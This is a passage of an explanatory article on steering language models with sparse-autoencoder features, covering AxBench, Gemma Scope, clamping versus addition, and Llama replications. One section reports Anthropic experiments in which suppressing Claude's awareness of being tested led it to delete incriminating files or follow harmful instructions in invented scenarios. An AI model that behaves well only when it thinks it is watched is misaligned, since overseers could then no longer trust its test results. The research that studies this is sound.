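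Prompts also had unexpected effects. Prompting for strong opposition to abortion produced fewer anti-abortion answers than prompting for general opposition, and prompting for strong support for abortion rights made the model much more hostile to immigration than prompting for general support did. Durmus and colleagues conclude that neither method is clearly better. The comparison can't settle the question because it covered only ten prompts and two subjects and didn't test whether the prompts affected general ability. But it does weaken the case for steering as a product feature, because writing a prompt costs almost nothing compared with training an SAE.

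### Why the label is a poor guide

Durmus and colleagues mainly conclude that they found their features by the texts that activate them, and the effect of steering a feature won't necessarily match those texts. This is unsurprising, since the effect depends on what the model's later layers do with the feature's direction, which the SAE's training doesn't take into account.

The bridge feature was an easy case because steering succeeded if the bridge appeared in the answer. On a bias test, the direction of the effect also matters. Texts that condemn sexism and texts that express it share a subject, so a user can't predict from a label that names only the subject whether steering will make the answers more or less biased.

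Some of the unexpected effects may have arisen because the researchers steered every token, including those in the user's question. The pro-life feature could therefore have changed how the model interpreted a question about immigration as well as how it answered. Steering only the answer would separate these effects. The researchers also worry that adding a large constant puts the model into "ungrammatical" states that it would never reach without steering. Negative factors always do this, because a feature's natural value never falls below zero, and half of the range in every comparison from −5 to 5 is negative.

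Anthropic's researchers suggest several alternatives for later work. One is to multiply a feature's value where it is already active, which would leave unrelated text alone. Another is to remove the activation's component along the feature's direction, and a third is to change one feature only when another is active. They also suggest that a larger SAE might separate concepts more cleanly, and that understanding how features interact might make steering more precise. They did not test any of these ideas or compare features with contrast vectors.

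The study covered 29 features out of millions, chosen for their connection to bias, so its results provide little evidence of how often an arbitrary feature can be steered. The researchers also acknowledge that multiple-choice tests measure only a narrow part of what a model does, and suggest having people compare the answers of steered models.

### Steering in newer Claude models

In Anthropic's later reports, steering is mainly a way to examine a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model often remarked during safety testing that a scenario looked like a test. This raised the question of whether it behaved well only because it had noticed. Anthropic steered against ten SAE features and four contrast vectors that seemed related to this awareness. The features had labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation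 or dream".

One experiment used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something unethical, such as deleting incriminating files. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Steering with each of the 14 directions made it mention testing significantly less often. With most directions, it misbehaved in 0 to 5% of scenarios. The highest rate was 8 or 9%, still below the roughly 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering. In a set of scenarios about financial crime, the model never misbehaved, even when steered.

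Anthropic added a control that the 2024 study had lacked by steering ten randomly chosen features with vectors of the same length as the other feature vectors. The random features reduced talk of testing less than the other features did and caused no misconduct, so the misconduct was not just an effect of steering strongly in any direction.

Anthropic paid less attention to side effects. It set the steering strength by hand, as a multiple of the average norm of the residual stream, looking for a visible effect without serious damage. Long conversations required a lower strength than single answers. Anthropic used a classifier to identify garbled transcripts and excluded them from the analysis, but it reported no test of the steered model's general abilities, so subtler damage could have gone unnoticed. In one example, steering with a contrast vector led the model to delete incriminating files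 without reasoning aloud about it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may just have impaired the model's reasoning. The company wants more systematic ways to choose strengths and measure such degradation.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, again lists SAE features among the tools for investigating the model's behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage about another attempt to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions from an operator and to assist with misuse, but the effects on Anthropic's other evaluations were limited. Anthropic suggests that the model might be more open to misuse in real settings than its tests indicate, or that considering whether a request is a test might be part of how it recognises misuse in any setting.

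Anthropic has also steered without an SAE. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's summary, they had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, ran the stories back through it and derived a vector for each emotion from the activations. Steering with these vectors changed the model's behaviour.

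## How well do Gemma's features steer with the public tools?

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024, two months after the bridge demo. Its more than 400 SAEs cover every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Anyone could use it to steer hundreds of features and publish how often steering worked and how often it failed, which nobody outside Anthropic could do for Claude. The main steering benchmark and the replies to it used Gemma 2, not the newer Gemma 3 models that Gemma Scope 2 covers.

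### A session on Neuronpedia

On Neuronpedia, users can steer these features without writing code or owning a graphics card. To make Gemma write about hair, for example, a user chooses a model and searches for "hair", and the site lists features whose labels match. Each feature has a page with its label, the texts on which it is most active and the tokens its direction makes more likely. The user picks a feature, sets a steering strength, types a prompt and compares the steered answer with the ordinary one. They can also change the length of the answer and the temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks tokens. Choosing a feature fixes the layer, because each SAE belongs to one layer.

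Finding a good steering strength takes trial and error. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) used their own code to steer a hair feature from layer 22 of Gemma 2 while the model continued the words "She saw a". At a low strength, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes and didn't mention hair. At a well-chosen strength, it wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, it just repeated the word "hair".

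A second feature, most active on the word "primary", did not steer usefully at any strength shown. At a medium strength the model wrote about a teacher, and at a high strength it repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Both features have a clear subject, so a user who saw only the labels would have no reason to expect one to work and the other to fail.

Neuronpedia also hosts Goodfire's SAE for Llama, and some of its later steering demos use directions that don't come from an SAE at all.

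### How AxBench grades a steered answer

Wu and colleagues published AxBench in January 2025 because no benchmark compared steering methods with one another and with prompting and fine-tuning. They tested the assistant versions of both Gemma 2 models, at layers 10 and 20 of the smaller one and layers 20 and 31 of the larger. For each layer they sampled 500 features and used their Neuronpedia labels as the concepts to bring into the model's answers. Between 63% and 72% of the concepts were about ordinary text, and the rest were about code or mathematics. Typical examples are "References to academic papers and their formatting" and "Layout attributes in a UI design context", which are harder to work into a conversation than the Golden Gate Bridge.

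The model had to bring each concept into its answers to ordinary, unrelated instructions. Wu and colleagues drew 10 instructions per concept from the public set Alpaca-Eval and generated answers of up to 128 tokens at 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other five to measure the result.

The judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, gave each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, using a separate prompt for each. The concept grade measures how fully the answer brings in the concept, the instruction grade measures whether it is about what the user asked, and the fluency grade measures whether it reads naturally. When Wu and colleagues tried a single prompt, the judge usually ignored a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency grade because a model could otherwise score well by producing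 disconnected words about the concept and the question. For the instruction grade, they told the judge to consider only the topic and disregard coherence and informativeness, so an answer can get a 2 on it without being correct or helpful.

The AxBench score combines the concept grade C, the instruction grade I and the fluency grade F in a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

In one published example, the concept was positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences, and the instruction was to explain natural selection. With the SAE feature turned up, Gemma 2 9B described natural selection as a very successful event and praised the attendees for their enthusiasm. The judge gave the answer 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, for a harmonic mean of 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2. When the model was prompted to include the concept instead of being steered, it explained how birds'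 beaks adapt and compared the process to an artist's work. That answer got 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5.

A single zero makes the whole score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the benchmark with other labels, asked Gemma for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, while steering a feature for China. The model recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The judge gave the answer 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for instruction. An ordinary average would be 1, but the harmonic mean is 0 because 1/I grows without limit as the instruction grade, I, approaches zero. An answer that strongly expresses the concept but ignores the question therefore scores no higher than gibberish.

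### Prompting won by a wide margin

The table gives the average AxBench scores that Wu and colleagues reported.

| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.637 | 0.714 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
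| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Contrast vector | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE feature, added | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| SAE feature, clamped | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.063 | 0.061 |

A single answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The average was 0.165, so at most about 17% of the answers steered with SAE features scored above zero. The other answers lacked the concept, ignored the question or were unreadable, even though Wu and colleagues had tuned the steering strength for each concept. Prompting beat SAE features on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half a win.

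The fine-tuning methods used 72 example answers per concept for training. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, and Wu and colleagues had the resources to do it for only 20 concepts on the smaller model. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a few small matrices to add to them. LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed, is closest to feature steering. It adds one direction per concept to the residual stream, but learns that direction from 144 labelled examples, half with the concept and half without. Generating the examples for a concept costs less than a cent. Like a contrast vector, ReFT-r1 requires the user to choose the concept in advance.

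Contrast vectors also beat SAE features, though modestly, winning on about 59% of concepts. This is the reverse of Templeton and colleagues' rough comparison on Claude. AxBench built its contrast vectors from the same 144 examples as ReFT-r1, rather than from just a few, and did not favour concepts on which features already worked.

Detecting a concept well did not guarantee steering well. A linear probe is a direction trained to tell texts with a concept from texts without it. Given one text of each kind, the probes ranked the one with the concept higher about 94% of the time, but they steered worse than SAE features. When Wu and colleagues replaced each concept's SAE feature with the one that best detected the concept in the examples, the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

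### Clamping did worse, perhaps because of the formula

In a side experiment, Wu and colleagues clamped the SAE features instead of adding their directions, and the average score fell by almost half. The difference between the two methods was largest on the smaller model and nearly disappeared at layer 31 of the larger one. They also noticed that clamping to small and large values had similar effects. Both brought in more of the concept and made the answers less relevant to the instruction.

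The clamping formula printed in AxBench may explain this. Anthropic's procedure subtracts the feature's current value, which is never negative. The AxBench formula instead subtracts the encoder's raw output, from before the last step removes negative values. If the raw output at some token is −20 and the target is 2, Anthropic's procedure adds 2 units of the feature's direction, while the AxBench formula adds 22. The amount added would then be large even at low settings, as the odd result suggests.

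The code may include the last step even though the formula omits it. But Jørgensen and Hansen included that step when they clamped features in Gemma 2 9B and got far better scores, though they used different labels and features. AxBench is therefore weak evidence against clamping as Anthropic did it.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had steered with many features that were unlikely to work. In their view, input features mainly respond to the text the model reads, while output features mainly affect what it writes next. The "primary" feature is an input feature, and the hair feature is an output feature. They devised a score to find output features and calculate it as follows.

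1. Multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into token predictions, and list the 20 tokens that come out highest.
2. Give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer the feature strongly.
3. Find the token from the list that now ranks highest as the next word. Multiply its probability by 1 − r/V, where r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary.
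4. Subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model.

The hair feature has an output score of 0.808, and the "primary" feature has a score of 0.000005. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of both Gemma models. Output scores were close to zero in the first half of the layers, and high scores appeared mostly in the last third. Few features scored high on both the output score and the input score, which measures how much the tokens that activate a feature overlap with the 20 tokens on its list.

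Removing features with low output scores roughly doubled the number of listed tokens in the steered text, from about 0.5 or 0.6 per answer to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random didn't help. But both measures count tokens from the same list, so a feature that does well on one is more likely to do well on the other. The paper's AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B is more informative because a judge grades the whole answer.

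| SAE features steered | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, all features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, which is the difference between the first and last rows. About 29% of the total gain at layer 20, and about 75% at layer 31, was present before they removed any features. Filtering multiplied their unfiltered scores by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

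Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because they used different instructions or because judge models are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and combined the grades in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's grades and then averages the results. Arad and colleagues first averaged each grade over five answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, while another gets 0, 2 and 2. Both score zero in AxBench, so their average is zero. Averaging the grades first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2. For the same grades, averaging first never gives a lower score and often gives a higher one.

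That makes it risky to compare their scores with the AxBench results for other methods, as the paper does. It reports that filtered features reach 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20, but that percentage matches a comparison of their 0.546 with LoRA's 0.602. ReFT-r1, the best method that steers activations with a single direction, scored 0.630, and 0.546 is about 87% of that. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the test, whereas the other methods were scored on all 500. In the sample from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. Someone who wants a concept whose feature fails the test still has to find another feature or method.

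Filtering features by output score helps users avoid wasted effort. Computing the score takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics card and requires no examples of the concept. But filtering probably misses some useful features. For example, a flattery feature could change the tone of an answer without strongly promoting any of 20 particular tokens.

### Features that are easier to interpret don't steer much better

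Since labels were so unreliable, SAEs with clearer features might steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs of their own, 30 each for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and a small Qwen model. They used five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity (the number of features active on a typical token). They measured interpretability by how well a language model could use a feature's label to predict which new texts would activate it, and they measured steering with AxBench scores.

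The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.298. Leaving ties aside, this means that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with hundreds of active features per token. For Gemma 2 2B alone, it was too weak to rule out chance. The result compares average scores for whole SAEs, so it doesn't directly show whether the more interpretable of two features in the same SAE will steer better.

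Wang and colleagues then chose the features that, when amplified, changed the model's confidence the most in either direction. They measured confidence as the average log probability of the most likely next tokens, so unlike the output score, this method doesn't need a list of expected tokens. They report that features chosen this way steered 52.5% better than features chosen by output score, and that among these features, interpretability had no relation to steering. The comparison may overstate their method's advantage, because they formed several groups of features, tested how well each group steered and kept the best group for each SAE.

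Feature rankings also become less reliable further down. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), none of the existing selection methods tested improved steadily as more of the top-ranked features were steered together. Beyond some number, features with little effect or the opposite effect outweighed the useful ones.

### New labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal of AxBench in May 2026. They matched features to tags that people had already attached to texts, instead of asking a language model to describe each feature. The texts came from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with subjects such as "baseball". The 11 forums covered cooking, law, sports and other fields.

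They counted a feature as present in a post if the share of tokens on which it was active exceeded a threshold. They then scored how well each feature's presence matched each tag, heavily penalizing features that were often active in posts without the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. For each pair, they generated answers to 20 instructions at each of 20 steering strengths and chose the strength by cross-validation, repeatedly tuning on some answers and testing on the rest.

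On several forums, the selected features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, far above what Wu and colleagues had found for SAE features. This held at both layer 17 and layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned their procedure only on layer 32, so the result at layer 17 is good evidence that they hadn't just fitted it to that layer. Prompting still scored higher. They couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well using the same procedure with a public set of SAEs.

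The match with LoRA is less impressive than it sounds, because LoRA was scored on the original AxBench concepts and the features on new, simpler labels. "Baseball" is easier to mention than layout attributes in a design context. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understood them better. LoRA might have improved too, but they did not train it on the new labels. They do have a good argument that easier labels don't explain everything. On the concept grade alone, their features nearly caught up with prompting, while features with Neuronpedia labels remained well behind.

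### How much was the labels, and how much the method?

Wu and colleagues state that in AxBench they chose the best steering factor separately for each concept, then multiplied it by that feature's own maximum activation. A shared strength, which Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used for all features, therefore can't explain the low scores. Poor tuning may have contributed a little, since Wu and colleagues chose each factor from only five answers.

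Labels and the choice of features matter much more. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels and got results largely consistent with AxBench's, so their gains don't come mainly from differences in how they ran the test. When they tested their selected features under the old Neuronpedia labels, those features still steered better than random ones, even when the output score had played no part in selecting them. Some of the improvement therefore came from picking better features, and the new labels added to it. The comparison is imperfect because the random features came from less sparse SAEs, but sparsity made little difference in a separate check.

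Jørgensen and Hansen succeeded by matching features to texts, while Wu and colleagues gained nothing from picking the best detector for each concept. The likely reason is that Wu and colleagues needed a feature for each of AxBench's 500 concepts, however poor the best match was. Jørgensen and Hansen could search across all their tags and features and keep only the 50 strongest matches. Their result shows that Gemma Scope contains features that steer well, but not whether it contains one for a particular concept.

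ReFT-r1 gives a rough idea of how much of the shortfall comes from steering with a single direction. It adds one direction at the same layer as the SAE feature, so any difference between their results comes from the choice of direction. In the larger model, replacing the SAE feature with ReFT-r1's direction closes about half of the gap to prompting at layer 20 and a little over a quarter at layer 31. Better features could perhaps recover that much, or more if ReFT-r1's directions aren't the best possible. These experiments give no evidence that steering along one direction can match a written instruction on Gemma 2 9B, where prompting scored above 1.07. A fairer estimate would need one study that tests selected features, LoRA and prompting on the same concepts, with the same judge and the same method of calculating scores.

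### Doubts about the judge

All of these scores depend on a language model's grades, and Jørgensen and Hansen found cases where the concept grade looks wrong. With a "spain" feature turned up, the steered model wrote a code example with its comment and output in Spanish, but the grading model gave it 0 for concept. With a "training" feature, the steered model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth, and with a "cavalry" feature, it wrote about a horse that was ready to eat. Both also got 0 for concept.

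These errors lowered the total score of only the horse answer. The Spanish answer also got 0 for instruction and the house answer got 0 for fluency, so both would have scored zero even with a perfect concept grade. Jørgensen and Hansen also had a small group of Danish undergraduates rate steered answers. The students gave somewhat higher grades than the judge on some points, but the trial was too small to show whether the judge's grades are biased towards one steering method. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest giving the judge a few graded examples, since AxBench provides only written instructions.

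Despite their better results, Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering for products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model, and they consider prompting hard to beat because the model was trained to follow prompts. The AxBench results support that description, since answers became less relevant to the instruction as the strength increased with every steering method Wu and colleagues tried. Jørgensen and Hansen still think steering can help researchers check feature labels, as Templeton and colleagues did with the bridge feature.

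## Has anyone reproduced Golden Gate Claude on Llama?

Llama is an obvious model for repeating the bridge demo because anyone can download it and several groups have trained SAEs for it. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes a chat interface that pairs Llama 3 8B with an SAE, but Goodfire was building a product, not trying to reproduce Anthropic's work. Two other projects did try, and both managed to steer Llama 3.1 8B. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to rebuild the demo with a different landmark and measured how well it worked. The chatbot talked about its landmark, but more than half of its answers failed on at least one of three basic grades. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested the claims of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on a range of features, mostly by reading the steered text.

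### A Llama that takes itself for the Eiffel Tower

David Louapre of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, chose the Eiffel Tower because he lives in Paris. As far as he knew in November 2025, nobody had publicly reproduced the demo. He used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained as an assistant, with public SAEs for seven of its 32 layers. He searched Neuronpedia and found Eiffel Tower features in all seven. He picked layer 15, where he found only one clear match, feature 21576, because Anthropic had also steered a middle layer.

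Judging by the texts that activate it, this feature is clean. Its strongest activations, which reach 4.77, fall on the last piece of the word "Eiffel", mostly in travel itineraries, and it is active on only about 7 tokens in 100,000. Neuronpedia's list of the tokens that its direction makes more likely is much less promising. It includes "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage" but nothing about Paris or towers. The output score devised by Arad and colleagues starts from a list of this kind, so their filter would probably have rejected the feature, even though it can steer the model.

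Louapre first tried it by hand on Neuronpedia and found that the right strength depended on the question.

| Prompt | Coefficient 8 | Coefficient 11 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | The model claims to be a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
| "Give me some ideas for starting a business" | No obvious effect, perhaps a hint of French food and culture | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

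No single steering strength works well for both prompts. Louapre doesn't explain why, but a list of business ideas follows a familiar template, so it may take stronger steering to make the tower appear in one. At strengths above 20, the model almost always produced gibberish. Anthropic's usual strengths of 5 to 10 times the maximum activation would be about 25 to 50 for this feature.

### The search for a usable strength

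Louapre then looked for the best compromise. He measured the norm of the activations at each layer, using the opening lines of *Moby-Dick*, and found it roughly equal to the layer's number, so about 15 at layer 15. He assumed that the steering coefficient should be no larger than this norm and tried values from zero up to about that size. At each value, the model answered 50 prompts at a temperature of 1, using at most 256 tokens for each answer.

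OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS acted as the judge and graded each answer on AxBench's three criteria of concept, instruction and fluency. Louapre added three measures that don't need a judge: how improbable the answer would have been for the unsteered model, how many of its three-token sequences were repeats, and whether it contained the word "Eiffel".

The results fell into three ranges:

- Below 5, the model behaved as if nobody had steered it. It didn't mention the tower, and its grades for instruction and fluency were close to 2.
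- Between 5 and 10, the tower began to appear, while the other two grades dropped rather suddenly. The change came at about 7 to 9.
- Above 10, even the tower disappeared. The model wrote strings such as "E E E E E", and its grades for instruction and fluency fell to zero.

The best overall score came at a strength of 8.5, which is 1.8 times the feature's maximum activation and a little over half the activation's norm. The average grades at that strength were about 0.75 for concept, 1.5 for instruction and 1.0 for fluency. The scores were too noisy to tell whether 8.5 is really better than a neighbouring value such as 8 or 9. At any one strength, some prompts gave good answers while others failed completely.

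### The result on 400 prompts

In a larger test, Louapre ran the model at a steering strength of 8.5 on 400 prompts from Alpaca-Eval, with answers of up to 512 tokens. The steered model scored 1.03 for concept inclusion, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency. He compared it with the unsteered model, using a system prompt that told it to include a recognisable reference to the Eiffel Tower in every answer. The prompted model scored 1.55 for fluency. The overall score was 0.44 for steering and 1.67 for prompting. With 400 answers per method, a difference of 14% of a standard deviation would be statistically significant, and this one is many times larger.

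The average overall score of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the steered answers got a zero for something, since every answer without a zero scores at least 1. Louapre also writes that about 20% of prompts have at least one zero, but the average would then have been at least 0.8. He may have had a later, improved version in mind. Taking the harmonic mean of the three average grades, as Arad and colleagues do, would raise the score for the same results from 0.44 to 1.0.

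Louapre considers his result more encouraging than AxBench's. But prompting also did much better in his test than in AxBench. His feature reached 26% of the prompting score, compared with 18% for the Gemma features in AxBench. Most of the apparent improvement could therefore come from an easy concept, a different judge or a different model.

Repetition accounted for much of the drop in the fluency and instruction grades. Across the sweep, both grades had a correlation of −0.9 with the share of repeated sequences. The judge also graded some answers questionably, as it had in tests on Gemma. It accepted misspellings of "Eiffel" but sometimes gave no credit for mentioning Paris or a large metal structure, so the concept grade may be somewhat too low.

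None of the three grades measures what people enjoyed about Golden Gate Claude, which talked as if it were the bridge. Louapre's prompt asked only for a reference to the tower, and he remarks that the prompted model seemed to mention it just to satisfy the instruction, without working it into the answer. He did not test a model prompted to be the Eiffel Tower, which would be a fairer comparison with the demo.

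### Less repetition, and more features

Louapre next tried to reduce the repetition. He lowered the temperature to 0.5 and added a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the score of any token the model has already used. Repetition fell, fluency improved, and the tower appeared as often as before. Louapre reports the two changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. Wu and colleagues considered a repetition penalty for AxBench but decided against it because ordinary users don't usually set one. The penalty is reasonable for a demo, but the steered activations still raise the scores of the same few tokens, and the penalty only stops the program from picking them repeatedly.

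He also suspected that one feature was not enough. Across the seven layers he had found 19 features that clearly referred to the Eiffel Tower, and he kept the 8 in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Trying every combination of eight strengths would have taken too long, so he used Bayesian optimisation. This method builds a statistical estimate of how the score depends on the strengths, tests the most promising combination, updates the estimate and repeats. Each test used a single answer to a single prompt. Bad answers could all score zero, however close they came to working, so for those the program also used a small penalty based on repetition and improbability to separate near misses from gibberish.

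Steering two features, and then all eight, gave an overall score only marginally better than steering one. Fluency and instruction following improved, while concept inclusion fell slightly. Louapre suggests that the search may have missed the best settings because the scores were noisy, or that the features were redundant. Redundancy is plausible because several of the same texts strongly activate both the layer 15 and layer 19 features, and because a change at layer 15 stays in the residual stream and reaches layer 19.

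Templeton and colleagues suspected that a single feature has to be steered so strongly because a real text about the bridge also activates many related features. Louapre's result does not count against this guess, because he kept only the features for the Eiffel Tower itself and discarded related ones, such as those for Paris, towers and famous landmarks. Testing the guess would require steering the features he discarded.

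### Does clamping work better than adding?

All the results up to the 400-prompt test came from additive steering. When Louapre switched to clamping at the same value of 8.5, the model brought up the tower more often, as measured by both the judge's grades and the count of the word "Eiffel", and the other measures didn't get worse. He shows the gain in charts but doesn't state its size. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite on Gemma.

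Louapre thinks the different models or concepts might explain the disagreement. He also proposes two ways clamping could help. It might stop the feature from climbing too high once the text is already about the tower. Or the model might contain "suppressor" features that reduce the tower's prominence when it is too high, and clamping might override them. He leans towards suppressors, because clamping improved concept inclusion but not fluency. He suggests looking for them in answers where the model backtracks, along the lines of "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not." He has not tested either idea.

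Another explanation is that people use the word "clamping" for several different operations. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a paper on training steering vectors, defines it without an SAE encoder, as removing the part of the activation that lies along the steering direction and then adding a fixed amount of that direction. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) applies clamping only to tokens where the feature is already active. The table shows what each version does at a target value of a.

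| Version of clamping | What it does | Where the feature is at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Sets the feature to a on every token | Adds a |
| Wu and colleagues, as printed | Adds a minus the encoder's raw output, which can be negative | Adds a or more, sometimes much more |
| *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* | Replaces the activation's component along the direction with a | Adds more or less than a, depending on that component |
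| *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* | Sets the feature to a only where it is above zero | Does nothing |

The last version could not have produced Golden Gate Claude, because a landmark feature has zero activation on almost every token of an ordinary conversation.

Anthropic's version of clamping adds 8.5 minus the feature's current value, which is never negative, so it never pushes harder than simply adding 8.5. It is hard to see why that would make the model mention the tower more often. It also wouldn't cancel suppression from earlier layers, because the feature's value stays at zero when something pushes the activation in the opposite direction, and clamping then adds the usual 8.5. Replacing the activation's component along the feature's direction would cancel that suppression. If the component were −2, clamping it to 8.5 would add 10.5,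 a stronger push than addition. Louapre printed code only for addition, so readers of his article can't tell which version of clamping he used.

He also tested clamping at only one strength, 8.5, which was the best value he had found for addition. A fair comparison would search for the best strength for each method separately. The case for clamping on Llama rests on one feature at one strength, while Wu and colleagues compared the methods on hundreds of features, using a formula that may have made the steering too strong. Jørgensen and Hansen later got good results from clamping on Gemma 2 9B, so the model family probably doesn't explain the difference in results.

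### Anthropic's claims tested on coffee

Ronge and his colleagues, at the Munich School of Philosophy and the California Institute of Technology, asked more broadly whether Anthropic's claims about interpreting features and steering with them hold up beyond selected examples. They could not examine Claude, so they assumed that models trained in similar ways develop similar features. If that assumption is wrong, their results on Llama could all be correct and still be weak evidence about Claude.

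They used Llama Scope, a public suite of SAEs, one for each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, with 32,768 features each. OpenAI's o4-mini labeled the features. They tried steering coefficients from −20 to 15, usually giving the model the opening words of a sentence to continue for 70 tokens. They used a temperature of 0.5, a repetition penalty and a fixed random seed. These settings resemble the ones Louapre adopted to make his model's output more readable, and a 70-token continuation has little room to become incoherent.

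They chose a layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" as their counterpart to the bridge feature. It was active on words such as "coffee" and "espresso" and their equivalents in German and Japanese, but missed more technical terms such as "portafilter" and "ristretto". To check its specificity, they wrote four sentences for each of Anthropic's four levels of relevance, on subjects ranging from quantum physics to a creamy cappuccino. The feature's activation rose with each level. These sixteen sentences are a much easier test than the roughly 1,000 activations Anthropic graded, because none was written to expose the feature's errors.

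Steering with the coffee feature also changed the model's output. At a coefficient of 2, the model's stated favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. At −2, a sentence about a Swedish breakfast product from Brazil no longer ended in "Arabica coffee" and instead described something "100% natural" and high in protein. The table gives further examples, some of which Ronge and colleagues count as failures.

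| Feature label | Layer | Coefficient | Start of the sentence | Change in the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, mourning and sadness | 17 | 10 | "The best thing that ever happened to me was" | From meeting a loved one to going blind |
| Lists and list-making | 16 | 15 | "Photosynthesis is characterized by" | From an explanation to a lettered list of pigments |
| Morocco | 18 | 10 | "A country in North Africa is called" | From Algeria to Morocco |
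| Morocco | 18 | 15 | "My day starts" | From a cup of coffee to "in the morning" |
| References to coffee | 29 | −20 | A sentence about lowering something at a funeral | From "coffin" to "casket" |
| Tennis | 16 | 1 | "My favorite sport is" | From baseball to soccer |
| Tennis | 16 | 2 | "My favorite sport is" | From baseball to tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 15 | 6 | "My favorite drink is" | From a margarita to tea, and only then coffee |
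| Pigeons and airborne topics | 18 | 2, 5 and 10 | "An example for a bird is" | From a hummingbird to an American robin |

The coffee feature's coefficient of 2 is much smaller than Louapre's 8.5, partly because coffee is a natural answer to a question about drinks, whereas Louapre needed the Eiffel Tower to turn up in answers about anything. The two coefficients may also be in different units. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which steers features for style and emotion, measured the directions of 40 features from Llama Scope and found lengths from 0.87 to 2.14. In Gemma Scope, every direction has a length of 1. Unless the software rescales the directions first, a coefficient of 10 on Llama Scope could produce a push of about 9 to 21, depending on the feature.

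Ronge and colleagues call their method clamping, but it was probably addition. In their main text, they describe multiplying the feature's existing value, which would have no effect on a sentence that doesn't mention coffee. In their appendix, they say that the coefficient multiplies the feature's direction, which fits their results better. The study therefore doesn't help settle whether clamping works better than adding.

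### Features that respond to the wrong things

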